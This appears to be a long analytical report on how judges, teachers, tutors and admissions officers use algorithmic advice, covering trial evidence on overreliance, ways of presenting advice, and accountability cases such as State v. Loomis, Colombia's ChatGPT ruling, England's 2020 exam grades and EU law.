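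Students may work harder simply because their teacher is wearing a strange device, so including the basic glasses makes this a stronger test. Tes, a British education magazine, reports that even the basic version made students less likely to try to "game" the software, possibly because they knew the teacher was watching. The full version also drew teachers' time towards students with lower starting scores, and the gap between them and their classmates narrowed. But the trial had only about six classes in each group and ran for two lessons. It doesn't show whether the gains would last, or whether teachers would still respond to the alerts after a year.

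Most newer studies with classroom teachers don't test suggestions made to the teacher during a lesson. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) covers 7,200 students in 55 classes, but it tests AI that instructors built into their own courses. In *Teacher-Authored Prompts for Configuring Student-AI Dialogue* (2026), a pilot with 16 school teachers and 878 students, teachers set up and oversaw their students' conversations with a chatbot. *ClassAid* (2026) comes closer, with a live dashboard for the instructor, but its developers tried it in only one graduate programming course with 54 students. *AIED's Unfinished Mission* (2026) discusses an assistant that a teacher could talk to during class, but as an idea for the future.

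### Feedback on how teachers talk

Teachers and tutors can also get advice between lessons, when no student is waiting. Software transcribes a recording of the lesson, measures how much the teacher talked and how often they built on students' ideas, and suggests changes for next time. Demszky, Hicke and colleagues tested this with 1,030 volunteer tutors in *Automated Feedback to Peer Tutors Increases Their Talk Moves and Learner Reasoning* (2026). The tutors, most of them high school students, taught small online groups preparing for the maths section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam.

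The researchers randomly assigned a third of the tutors to receive no feedback. Compared with them, the others asked for students' ideas 8% more often and built on what students said 9% more often. Their students explained their reasoning 15% more often, but from a low base of 1.6 times an hour, so the gain was about one more explanation every four hours.

Some tutors followed the advice almost word for word. Three of the 17 tutors the researchers interviewed said they had switched from asking whether anyone had questions to asking what questions students had. The researchers had included this change in their instructions to the language model that wrote the suggestions.

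But tutors still did more than 90% of the talking, and many of those interviewed said that students didn't respond when invited to speak. Attendance, satisfaction and practice-test scores did not change either. The estimates suggest that any average gain on the practice tests was probably no more than about half a percentage point. Four weeks is a short time to raise test scores, but the result shows that software can improve teaching, as measured by the software itself, without any visible effect on learning.

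Demszky and colleagues cite an earlier randomised trial in which this kind of feedback also led K-12 teachers to ask 20% more "focusing questions", which prompt students to explain their own thinking instead of leading them to the teacher's answer. The feedback did not change anything else the trial measured about how the teachers talked.

### Why a suggestion may help more than a risk flag

After an early warning flag, a counsellor still has to work out what is wrong, find help and wait years to see the result. When a tool suggests a question, the tutor can help the student at once by asking it.

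Mistaken suggestions during teaching also do less harm. If a hint confuses a student, the tutor can see this in the student's reply and try another, losing perhaps a minute. A needless stay in jail or a false accusation of cheating is much harder to undo. A suggested reply may still anchor a tutor, as a suggested mark anchors a marker, but the tutor can try again in the next message.

Students learned more when teachers wore the glasses, even though the glasses showed teachers only whom to visit, not what to say, and so worked more like a flag than a suggestion. Teachers spent about 24 seconds per visit on average, often just asking "So what should you do next?" A flag may therefore be enough when the teacher is in the room, already knows how to help and can act immediately.

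Immediate results can also mislead tutors. In the LearnLM trial, students who chatted with a tutor did 26 percentage points better than those given a written hint when they retried the same question, but only 4.5 points better on the next topic. A tutor who judged each message by the student's next answer would greatly overestimate how much the student had learned, and giving away the answer would look like the best strategy.

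The trials also do not compare suggestions with flags on the same outcome. Tutor CoPilot raised pass rates on tests that students took minutes later, while dropout flags are meant to change whether students graduate years later.

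## Ways of presenting advice that help people use it better

The effect of advice can depend on when it appears, what comes with it, and what a person must do to reject it. According to *Show me the evidence* (2026), most remedies for overreliance either get people to weigh the evidence themselves or help them judge how reliable the system is. A remedy works if people follow correct advice more often and incorrect advice less often.

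### Showing how uncertain a score is

A score shown as a single number looks more certain than it is. Two models can be equally accurate overall and still score the same person differently, so the score depends partly on which model an institution chose. Showing a range might stop people from relying on small differences between scores. Wisconsin's dropout system did this internally, using its margin of error.

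Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, measured how much this arbitrariness affects real decisions. They worked with the admissions office of a highly selective US university in 2022, after it had made test scores optional. Admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application, where 10 meant the applicant most resembled people the university had admitted before. Officers could use the score to decide which applications to read early or look at again, but it did not admit or reject anyone automatically.

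The researchers built two models by the same method, training one on a single year of past applications and the other on two years. For each of 19,545 applications, they randomly chose which model's score to show the officers. Officers saw one score and did not know which model had produced it. The experiment therefore tests whether arbitrary differences in scores sway decisions, but not whether showing officers the uncertainty in the scores would help.

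The models gave different scores to 14,305 applicants (73%), and the two scores were about two points apart on average. Officers admitted 4.4% of these applicants when they saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one. The difference of 0.4 percentage points (standard error 0.3) could easily be due to chance, and Lee and colleagues conclude that decisions barely depended on which score officers saw. But an effect of 1 percentage point is also consistent with the data, and that would raise an applicant's chance of admission by a quarter, from 4% to 5%.

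The paper's table of effects by the size of the gap between scores also has the signs reversed for cases where the first model gave the higher score. With the signs corrected, seeing the higher score raised admissions by about 1.1 points among applicants whose scores differed by two to six points. Chance alone would rarely produce this result, but this is only one of many ways to group the applicants, and the effect runs the other way at a gap of five points. The result is therefore only tentative evidence that larger differences swayed some decisions.

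Officers may have ignored the scores, or used them but treated a gap of a point or two as unimportant. If they ignored the scores, adding a range would change nothing. Admission rates rose steadily with the scores, but they would have done so even if nobody had looked at the scores, because the models were trained to predict such decisions.

### Giving advice only when it is likely to help

Advice can't improve a judgement that is already right, and may make it worse. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) built a system designed to withhold advice in those cases. The person first estimates the chance that a defendant will break the terms of release. A second model compares that estimate with the algorithm's and with the facts of the case, and shows the algorithm's estimate only if it is likely to be more accurate than the person's. Noti and Chen trained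 this model on 6,250 predictions that 250 people had made in an earlier experiment.

In the test, 1,096 lay people recruited online each assessed 50 real defendants. Each prediction scored 1 minus the squared error, so a prediction of 30% risk for a defendant who broke the terms scored 1 − 0.7² = 0.51.

| When people saw the algorithm's estimate | Average score |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 |
| In randomly chosen cases | 0.755 |
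| Always, after making their own estimate | 0.770 |
| When the second model expected it to help | 0.781 |
| Only when it really was closer to the truth | 0.825 |

The last row relies on knowing what each defendant later did, so it shows the most that better timing could achieve. The algorithm alone scored about 0.80. Showing advice in randomly chosen cases did worse than always showing it, so the benefit came from choosing the right cases rather than from giving less advice.

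Selective advice also changed which mistakes people made. Suppose that 30 of 100 defendants would break the terms, and that a predicted risk above 30% counts as high. At the error rates in the experiment, people who always saw the advice would wrongly rate 27 defendants as high risk and miss 13 who would break the terms. People given selective advice would wrongly rate 16 as high risk and miss 15. A court that cares most about missed risks might not see this as an improvement.

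People also took the advice more seriously when it was rare. When it differed from their own estimate, they adopted it exactly 74% of the time with selective advice and 31% of the time when it always appeared. Selective advice is therefore also more influential when it is wrong. The second model was right about whether to advise in only 74% of cases.

A court would need judges to enter an estimate for every defendant before the system could decide whether to show its advice. The gain might also be small. In Dane County, the best rule researchers found for when to show the PSA would have cut the error rate by one percentage point.

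### Deciding before seeing the advice

Advice can't anchor people's initial view if they commit to that view before seeing the advice. Noti and Chen describe an earlier experiment in which lay people who made their own prediction before seeing the algorithm's did better than those who saw the advice in any other format.

The advice still misled people who made their own estimate before seeing it. Noti and Chen reanalysed the data and found that the person's first estimate was closer to the truth than the algorithm's in 36% of predictions. In 32% of those cases, the person then changed it for the worse, so the advice worsened about 12% of all predictions.

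People's first estimates also become less independent of the algorithm as they practise with it. In Noti and Chen's experiment, people who never saw advice predicted zero risk 10.5% of the time, and those predictions were more accurate than their average. The algorithm never predicted zero, and people who always saw its estimates almost stopped predicting zero too, even in the estimates they made before seeing the algorithm's. People who received selective advice continued to predict zero.

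*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested several "cognitive forcing functions", features meant to make people think before they accept advice. These features reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but mainly helped people who enjoy demanding thought. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) points out that users gave the lowest ratings to the versions that worked best, so an institution that asked its staff to choose a design might reject the most useful one.

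Marking software could easily hide its suggestion until the teacher enters a mark. This would be harder to do in a bail hearing that lasts a few minutes.

### Why explanations can make wrong advice more convincing

An explanation should help people notice when advice rests on a mistake. But a system can usually give a plausible reason for a wrong answer, and people who don't check the reason may take it as a sign that the system is competent.

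*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared a simple display of advice with richer ones. People agreed with the advice more often with the richest display than with the simplest, but they were no better at telling good advice from bad. The advice was right 75% of the time. The share of right advice that people followed rose from 67.8% with the simplest display to 77.4% with the richest, while the share of wrong advice that they overrode fell from 43.8% to 35.4%.

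Per 100 cases, the change looks like this:

| | Simplest display | Richest display |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (out of 75) | 51 | 58 |
| Wrong advice overridden (out of 25) | 11 | 9 |
| Correct decisions | 62 | 67 |

Accuracy rose only because most of the advice was right. If half of it had been wrong, the same change in behaviour would have improved accuracy by less than 1 point. Copying the advice every time would have given 75 correct decisions.

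*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of quiz teams working with AI, suggests why explanations don't help people tell good advice from bad. The features of an explanation that made people trust it differed from those that predicted a correct answer. Teams abandoned a correct answer because of wrong advice only 1.7% of the time, but this rose above 10% when several AI systems gave the same wrong answer. Teams that were good at the quiz were not always good at using AI, and some relied on it too little.

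*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reviews evidence that explanations reduce overreliance only when they make checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. In one study it describes, explanations raised trust in both right and wrong suggestions, while clickable sources had a more balanced effect. Making advice easy to check doesn't always prevent overreliance, though. The Greek teachers who saw a wrong mark had a list of the correct answers beside it, and much of the error remained.

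A system could also give reasons why its advice might be wrong. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies in which such counter-explanations reduced overreliance more than supporting explanations did, and proposes showing them when the user's trust is high.

In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, Yacoby, Green and colleagues asked eight sitting US judges who already used the PSA to think aloud while deciding invented bail cases. After each decision, the judges saw which single change to the defendant's record would have changed the recommendation. In Eddie Armstrong's case, such an explanation might have been that one old misdemeanour conviction would raise his new-arrest score from 3 to 4. These explanations are meant to show how sensitive the tool is to one fact.

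At first, the judges mistook the hypothetical changes for real ones. In court, this could lead a judge to detain someone because of a conviction he does not have. Once the judges understood that the changes were hypothetical, they ignored the explanations, since their job was to decide about the actual defendant. Only one said they would doubt the tool if changing a single fact caused a large jump in its output. Eight judges are too few to measure an effect, but their reactions were very consistent, and this misunderstanding would not have been predictable from lay people's results.

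The layout of advice also matters. ideas42's *Redesigning NYC's Pretrial Release Assessment* (2021) notes that people tend to give too much weight to what someone tells them in person, so judges may set aside a written report after hearing a lawyer. The design firm says its new report can increase use of the recommendation, but greater use is an improvement only if judges were wrong to reject the advice.

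### Requiring written reasons for an override

Requiring a judge to write down a reason for overriding the advice might make them reconsider an override based on a hunch. It could also deter a good override, because following the advice becomes easier even when the advice is wrong. The requirement helps only if people are more willing to write a reason when they have a good one.

Kentucky required judges to give a reason for overriding the recommendation, but the same law introduced both the requirement and the recommendation, so their effects can't be separated. Evidence from child welfare suggests that people can still correct mistakes when overrides are harder. Lee and colleagues describe a study by De-Arteaga and co-authors in which hotline staff needed a supervisor's approval to override a risk score. The staff were still less likely to follow miscalculated scores. But the study doesn't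 show whether they would have corrected more errors without the approval rule.

Using a checklist in every case avoids favouring the algorithm's recommendation. The AEA RCT Registry describes a planned trial in which judges first rank the importance of a defendant's criminal history, flight risk and danger to the public, then rank the importance of housing and employment, and finally consider alternatives to cash bail. The Russell Sage Foundation says the checklist is meant to slow judges down and make their decisions more systematic. Neither page reports results.

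### Training and feedback

Training can teach people how a tool works or which facts deserve attention. Yacoby and colleagues gave four of their eight judges a longer lesson on the tool's explanations. Nearly all of the four could then explain them correctly, but they still didn't use them. Training had more effect in Pakistan, where it changed how judges used JudgeGPT, but the trial did not measure whether they got better at spotting its mistakes.

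Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges which facts outside the algorithm are worth considering, such as what a defendant can afford when the judge sets money bail. This is plausible because the more accurate judges said they gave such facts more weight, but those judges may also be better at interpreting the same facts. Nobody in the study received the training.

Lay people predicted crime better in experiments that told them immediately whether each guess was right. A judge can't get the same feedback, because she finds out whether a defendant would reoffend only if she releases him (the "selective labels problem"). She hears about her mistakes only when she was too lenient, so she may become stricter even if most of her mistakes are needless detentions.

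Summary statistics can have the same bias. Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Providing Feedback to Judges in Texas and New York*, registered a trial with about 180 judges. Half would receive regular reports on their release rates and "good conduct rates", the share of released defendants who come to court and aren't rearrested within three months. A lenient judge could raise her good conduct rate by jailing more people, without predicting any better. A fairer report would compare her with the algorithm at the same release rate, as Angelova and colleagues did.

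Information can also change beliefs without changing decisions. The Brown Daily Herald's *Judges’ awareness of racial bias does not mitigate disparities* (2026) reports a talk by Will Dobbie about a five-year experiment in two court systems. Many judges were wrong about their own release rates and the racial gaps in them. Training and accurate statistics corrected their beliefs, but the gaps remained. The article gives no figures, so there may have been a small effect, and the experiment concerned racial disparities rather than algorithmic advice. It is unclear from the article whether this is the trial that Dobbie and Yang registered.

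Public pressure might achieve more than private information. The William T. Grant Foundation describes a planned trial that would combine private feedback with public report cards for about 50 Texas bail judges. The Texas Center for Justice and Equity's *Harris County Felony Pretrial Detention Report* (2025) shows what a card can contain, such as a judge's rank among colleagues on racial gaps in the share of defendants held because they can't afford bail. Such a ranking may shame a judge into changing, but it doesn't show which defendants the judge assessed wrongly.

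Teachers can get better feedback on marking because a second marker can grade the same essay, whether or not the teacher accepted the software's suggestion, without seeing that suggestion or the first mark. Over a term, the teacher could learn which kinds of override moved marks closer to colleagues' judgements. Feedback on help for struggling students is harder to interpret, since nobody sees how a tutored student would have done without the tutor.

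### Limiting overrides or leaving discretion intact

Angelova and colleagues argue that no single rule about overriding an algorithm suits every judge, because the best judges improve on the algorithm while most might do better by following it strictly. If so, a court could limit overrides by less accurate judges.

In their figures, judges' misconduct rates averaged 2.4 percentage points above the algorithm's, with the weaker group 3.5 points above it and the rest 1.5 points below. If all judges handle equal numbers of cases, about 78% of judges must be in the weaker group. As a rough estimate, requiring every judge to follow the algorithm would remove the 2.4-point gap. Requiring only the weaker group to follow it would lower the average rate by about another 0.3 points (22% of 1.5), because the other judges would keep their advantage. Restricting everyone would therefore lose fairly little.

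That calculation assumes that a court can identify the weaker judges, that the algorithm stays accurate, and that preventing misconduct is the only aim. A new judge has no record, and some judges with poor records were partly unlucky. The rule may also be too strict, as Dane County's seems to have been. Even a judge who usually predicts badly may notice that the tool has counted someone else's conviction against the defendant.

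Giving judges full discretion also helps a court check its tool. If judges followed every recommendation, nobody the algorithm recommended detaining would be released, so the court could not see how such people behave when free. An algorithm that had become too harsh could then look successful for years.

The case for limiting overrides is therefore good where a court has tested its tool locally and has long records for each judge, but weak where it has simply adopted a rule from elsewhere. Even courts with that evidence should let judges correct factual errors and act on new information. A court could start by sending overrides from judges with poor records to a second judge, and compare the results at the same release rate. The case is weaker still for essay marking, because even good models agree only moderately with human markers.

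### Which remedies have field evidence

Dobbie's experiment tested training and feedback in real courts and found no visible change in racial gaps in release, but it did not test whether they help judges use algorithmic advice. The trial in Pakistan gives field evidence that training changes how judges use a tool. The admissions experiment took place during real decisions, but it varied the score and not the way officers saw it, so it did not test whether showing uncertainty helps. The Kentucky and child-welfare evidence also comes from real decisions, but it can't isolate the effect of requiring written reasons.

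The evidence for selective advice, explanations and having people decide before they see the advice comes from laboratory studies, mostly of lay people. Deciding first is the easiest to try in schools, because marking software would only have to hide its suggestion for a few minutes.

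## Who answers for a decision made with algorithmic advice

Courts and schools that adopt a tool usually promise that a person will make the final decision. This establishes whose name goes on the order or mark sheet, but not whether that person can explain the decision, whether anyone can contest it, or what happens if it was wrong.

### Four parts of accountability

Someone answers for a decision if they have the power to make it, give reasons for it, face a possible challenge to it, and bear a consequence for getting it wrong. Deference can weaken all four while a person still signs:

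| | A judge who defers to a risk score | A teacher who defers to a suggested mark |
|---|---|---|
| Power | May depart from the advice but never does | May change the mark but has no time to read the essay |
| Reasons | Writes "high risk" without knowing what raised the score | Copies the software's comments |
| Challenge | The lawyer can dispute the judge's reasoning but not the formula's | The student doesn't know that software proposed the mark |
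| Consequence | Blames the tool, while its makers point to the judge's discretion | Blames the software the school bought |

The parts also depend on one another. If a judge can't say why a score is high, the defence has nothing to rebut and an appeal court has little to review.

Decision-makers often face weak consequences for bad decisions even without an algorithm. People generally can't sue American judges over their rulings, so a bad decision usually leads to a reversal at most, although voters can remove elected judges. Albright's Kentucky study suggests that algorithmic advice can spread the blame further. Losano (2026), in *La inteligencia artificial y el derecho fundamental al juez natural*, asks whether the judge who signed an AI-drafted judgment or whoever created the program should answer for errors in it.

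### State v. Loomis

The best-known American ruling on risk scores at sentencing is the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His presentence report included a COMPAS assessment that rated him high risk on all three of its scales, and a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone went to prison.

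The trial judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "high risk to the community". The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to six years of confinement followed by five of supervision.

Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, treated its formula as a trade secret, so Loomis could see 21 questions and answers about his record, such as his 12 previous arrests, but not how much each one counted. His expert witness said the court didn't know whether COMPAS was comparing him with people in Wisconsin, New York or California.

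The Supreme Court of Wisconsin replied that Loomis could check the answers and argue that other facts showed the scores were wrong. That helps a defendant if his arrests were miscounted, but not if he thinks the formula gives arrests too much weight. Unlike Loomis's lawyer, a defence lawyer in Dane County can see from the PSA's published table that a pending charge adds three points to the score for a new arrest, and can argue that it should matter less in a particular case.

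Loomis argued that COMPAS counted sex as a risk factor, while the state said the program only compared men with other men. The court allowed either use because it accepted that including sex made the predictions more accurate.

**What the court allowed.** Judges may consider COMPAS scores, but may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. A score also can't be the deciding factor in whether someone can live safely in the community under supervision. The judge has to give other reasons that independently support the sentence, and the presentence report must list these limits along with five warnings:

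- The maker has kept secret how COMPAS weighs facts and calculates scores.
- The scores use group data, so they can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a study validating it for Wisconsin. Such tools need constant monitoring and updating.
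- Its makers designed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

These warnings advise caution but don't specify how far a judge should discount a score. The limits are also hard to reconcile with the uses the court approved. A judge may use a low score to help divert someone from prison but may not use a score to determine whether someone goes to prison, and for a borderline defendant those are the same decision.

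The Supreme Court let the sentence stand because it accepted the trial judge's statement, made at a later hearing, that the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without COMPAS. It concluded that the judge had given the scores little or no weight. But the judge gave this account after Loomis had challenged the sentence, and people don't always notice what influenced them. Loomis's lawyer also conceded that he would not have contested the sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS, which suggests that judges can reduce their risk of appeal by not disclosing that they relied on a score.

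Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, calls the court's reasoning circular. Scores can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so courts have no reason to use scores if they may not change any. This is a strong objection to the court's explanation of why Loomis's sentence stood. It is weaker against the general rule, because the other facts of a case may support several conditions of supervision, and a score could help a judge choose among them.

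Two justices who agreed with the result wrote separately. Chief Justice Roggensack stressed that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it, and complained that the majority used the words interchangeably. An appeal court reading a transcript would struggle to tell which of the two a judge had done. Justice Abrahamson wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a "significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked both sides how it worked and received few answers, yet had refused Northpointe's request to submit a brief. She would have required trial judges to discuss a tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record, which would give a defendant more to challenge than a standard list of warnings.

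### A Colombian judge who consulted ChatGPT

In *Sentencia T-323 de 2024*, Colombia's Constitutional Court considered whether a judge or a chatbot had decided a case. A mother had asked a health insurer to waive fees for her autistic son and pay for his transport to therapy. A judge ruled in her favour, and in January 2023 an appeal judge upheld that decision in a ruling that included answers copied from ChatGPT.

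The court found no breach of the right to due process. In the ruling, the appeal judge stated a conclusion, identified the relevant law and precedent, and applied them to the boy's case before mentioning ChatGPT. The court therefore concluded that the judge had reached the decision before using ChatGPT. It also found that the judge had protected the family's privacy by entering no personal data, but had not fully met the duties of transparency and responsibility.

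The order of the paragraphs is weak evidence of when a judge decided, because a judge who asked a chatbot first could write up the ruling in the same order. In this case, the lower court had already reached the same basic result, so it is more believable that ChatGPT did not determine the outcome. Where there is no earlier ruling, a dated record of the judge's questions and the chatbot's answers would be better evidence.

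The Corte Constitucional told court staff to follow 12 principles, including transparency, verification, human control and not replacing human reasoning. It gave the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura, the council that administers the courts, four months to issue guidance on generative AI. The council told judicial staff across the country about the ruling in *Circular PCSJC24-37* (2024).

### Court rules in the United States, the United Kingdom and India

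Courts elsewhere have also kept responsibility with the judge, but differ on how much they require judges to record or disclose.

California's Rule of Court 10.430, adopted in 2025, requires any court that allows generative AI to have a policy on its use, including steps to check the accuracy of its output. The rule covers court staff, and judges when they are not deciding cases. California has only an advisory standard for judges' work on cases.

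The judiciary of England and Wales reminds judges in its 2025 guidance that they are personally responsible for material produced in their name, which makes clear who answers for an error. But the guidance doesn't generally oblige judges to describe the research or preparation behind a judgment, and a litigant who doesn't know that a judge used AI is less likely to find an error.

India's Kerala High Court went further in its 2025 policy for the state's district courts. The policy bans using AI to reach findings or decide what order to make, and requires courts to keep a detailed record of each use. Such a record could help settle the question that the Colombian court had to answer from the order of the paragraphs, but it helps the parties only if they can see it.

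### The 2020 exam grades in England

In 2020, the government cancelled England's school exams because of the pandemic. Teachers submitted the grade they thought each student would have achieved, and ranked the students in each subject. The exams regulator, Ofqual, feared that the grades would be too generous, so it used a formula to standardise them.

For larger groups, the formula did not use the teacher's grade. It used the school's past results and its students' earlier attainment to estimate the spread of grades the school should receive, then assigned those grades in rank order. If the formula gave a class of 30 only two top grades, the student ranked third could not get one, however good her work was. Very small groups kept their teachers' grades, which helped private schools because they more often had small classes.

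On 13 August, almost 40% of A-level grades, which decide university places, came out lower than the teachers' assessments. Students protested, and four days later the government and Ofqual withdrew the calculated grades. Students received their teacher's grade, unless the formula had given them a higher one.

For most students, no teacher could override the result, so this was not decision support. A student could not appeal on the ground that she would have done better than the formula predicted, but schools could appeal if, for example, Ofqual had used the wrong data. The episode led Ofqual's chief regulator to resign later that month.

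The formula's effects were also unusually easy to see. Hundreds of thousands of students got their results on the same morning and could compare them with their teachers' expectations. When a suggested mark leads a teacher to grade two points lower, it affects one student at a time, and the student never sees the mark the teacher would have given alone.

### Challenging a mark or an accusation now

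Ofqual does not allow exam boards in England to mark students' work using AI alone. A student who doubts an exam mark can ask her school to request a review from the exam board and then appeal. After that, Ofqual can check whether the board followed the correct procedure.

University students in England and Wales can appeal to their university and then complain, free of charge, to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator. The adjudicator can examine whether the process was fair but can't replace an academic's judgement of the work. This makes an accusation based only on a detector score easier to contest than a low mark. If a marker approved the software's mark without reading the essay, there was arguably no academic judgement to protect, but the student would first have to find out that this had happened.

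The US Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act lets parents and adult students inspect education records and ask the school to correct inaccurate ones, but they can't use it to contest the grade a teacher chose to give. A student could use it to request a detector report on file, but would have to use the school's own procedures to challenge a finding of cheating.

A successful challenge to a decision may also come too late to prevent harm. The nursing student whom Australian Catholic University wrongly accused missed out on a graduate post before she cleared her name.

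### When a score counts as a decision in Europe

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. The organisation must also provide safeguards, such as the right to have a person intervene and the right to contest the outcome.

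In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union limited organisations' ability to avoid these rules by having an employee approve each result. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), the case was the court's first chance to interpret Article 22.

A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told OQ her score but, like Northpointe, cited trade secrecy when she asked which facts it used and how it weighted them. It also said that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

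The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a score is a decision under Article 22 when it plays a "determining role" in what someone else decides. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was poor. The Court of Justice reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in OQ's legal protection. SCHUFA could withhold an explanation on the ground that it had made no decision, and the bank couldn't give one because it generally wouldn't know how the score worked.

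Most bail scores would probably not meet this test, because judges often depart from them. The GDPR also does not cover criminal law enforcement, which falls under a separate European directive with similar restrictions on automated decisions.

The judgment could matter more in schools. A European university might open a misconduct case against every student whose detector score exceeds 80%. Even if a member of staff signs each letter, the score in effect determines who gets one. Students could argue that Article 22 applies if the case affects them seriously enough, for example by delaying their degrees.

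Courts applying this test shouldn't rely on agreement rates alone, because a bank that looked only at people's debts might still refuse most of those with low scores.

### The AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates tools as well as individual decisions. Its list of high-risk uses includes systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. In education, the list covers systems that decide admissions, evaluate learning outcomes, assess the level of education a student should receive, or detect cheating during tests. The last item refers only to tests, so it may not cover tools that detect cheating in essays written at home.

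A system on the list can still be exempt from the high-risk rules if it only does a narrow or preparatory task and does not profile people. A developer might claim this exemption for a program that summarises court files, although a summary can determine which facts a judge sees. In the SCHUFA case, by contrast, the court refused to treat the score as merely preparatory.

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output, stop the system and stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Awareness may not be enough, since studies cited by Green found that automation bias persisted even when people had been trained and explicitly told to check the system.

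Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses a high-risk system's output to make a decision that significantly harms their interests. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This could help a student discover that software had proposed her mark.

Most of this is not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the Act, postponed the duties for these high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The right to an explanation depends on the same high-risk list, so it may have little practical effect before then.

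### Can people oversee these tools?

Rules such as Article 14 assume that people can notice when a tool is wrong. Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasised that people should keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

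He argues that most evidence shows people can't provide the protection these policies expect. They accept bad advice, reject good advice and sometimes apply advice unequally by race. Governments also often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to judge its predictions, which makes the task harder than it looks.

Green's larger objection is that oversight makes poor tools look safe. An agency can praise an algorithm as more objective than its employees, then answer criticism by saying that an employee always has the final word. When something goes wrong, the employee takes the blame. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigators, and the companies behind the system blamed the people using it. Both had far more control than the investigators over whether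 the police used an unreliable system.

The best evidence from bail courts partly supports Green. Most judges in Angelova and colleagues' study made worse decisions when they overrode the algorithm, but a minority improved on its recommendations. The law students who reviewed debt cases caught most of their assistant's mistakes, so human oversight can be useful even though it is unreliable.

Defenders of human review can also reply that average accuracy misses rare errors. Suppose a court receives 1,000 recommendations, ten of which rely on the wrong person's criminal record. Judges correct six of these. In the other 990 cases, their overrides improve ten decisions and worsen 20. Overall, human review improves 16 decisions and worsens 20, so a study of average results would count against it, even though six people avoided a decision based on someone else's crimes. A court could keep most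 of this benefit by letting judges correct the record and recalculate the score, even if it restricted other overrides.

Another defence concerns dignity. A person facing jail may deserve to have someone listen and take responsibility for the decision, even if that doesn't make the decision more accurate. Green takes this concern seriously and cites an argument that individual justice requires human judgement where a decision raises ethical questions. But a judge who signs whatever the tool recommends doesn't protect dignity, so this defence supports giving judges enough time and information to hear the case.

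Green would place the main responsibility on the agency. Before using an algorithm, the agency would have to publish a written justification, with evidence that the algorithm is suitable and that any human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval.

In Wisconsin, such a rule would have exposed the lack of a local validation study for COMPAS before the tool reached Loomis's judge. It would also have required evidence that dropout labels helped students before schools used them for a decade. But an agency could still present weak evidence persuasively, and reviewing a tool in advance cannot catch an incorrect conviction in one defendant's file. Courts and schools therefore need both kinds of check.

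### How litigants and students judge these decisions

People can lose confidence in a decision because a machine helped make it, or become too willing to accept it. The ResponseSource press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* describes a study in which researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 British adults to imagine losing a court case that a judge had decided with help from AI. Some participants read how the AI worked, some how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation.

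| Average on a seven-point scale | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

The researchers think explanations build trust mainly by showing respect for the person affected. Even participants who received an explanation reported confidence only slightly above the middle of the scale and still leaned towards appealing. The participants had not actually lost anything, and the study had no group whose case a judge decided without AI, so it can't show how much the AI reduced trust.

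Fewer appeals are good only if the people who decide not to appeal had weak cases. The press release mentions no comparison between correct and incorrect rulings, so the explanations may have discouraged justified appeals as much as weak ones. A court that measured its success by trust could have fewer appeals and just as many mistakes. It would learn more by checking a random sample of AI-assisted rulings, including those that nobody appealed.

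There is less evidence on how students judge AI-assisted decisions. In the Brazilian school trial, students were more likely to find the comments on their essays useful when human graders were involved, but their scores were almost no higher. Students may value a person's attention for reasons test scores don't capture, or they may trust a comment more when they know a person wrote it.
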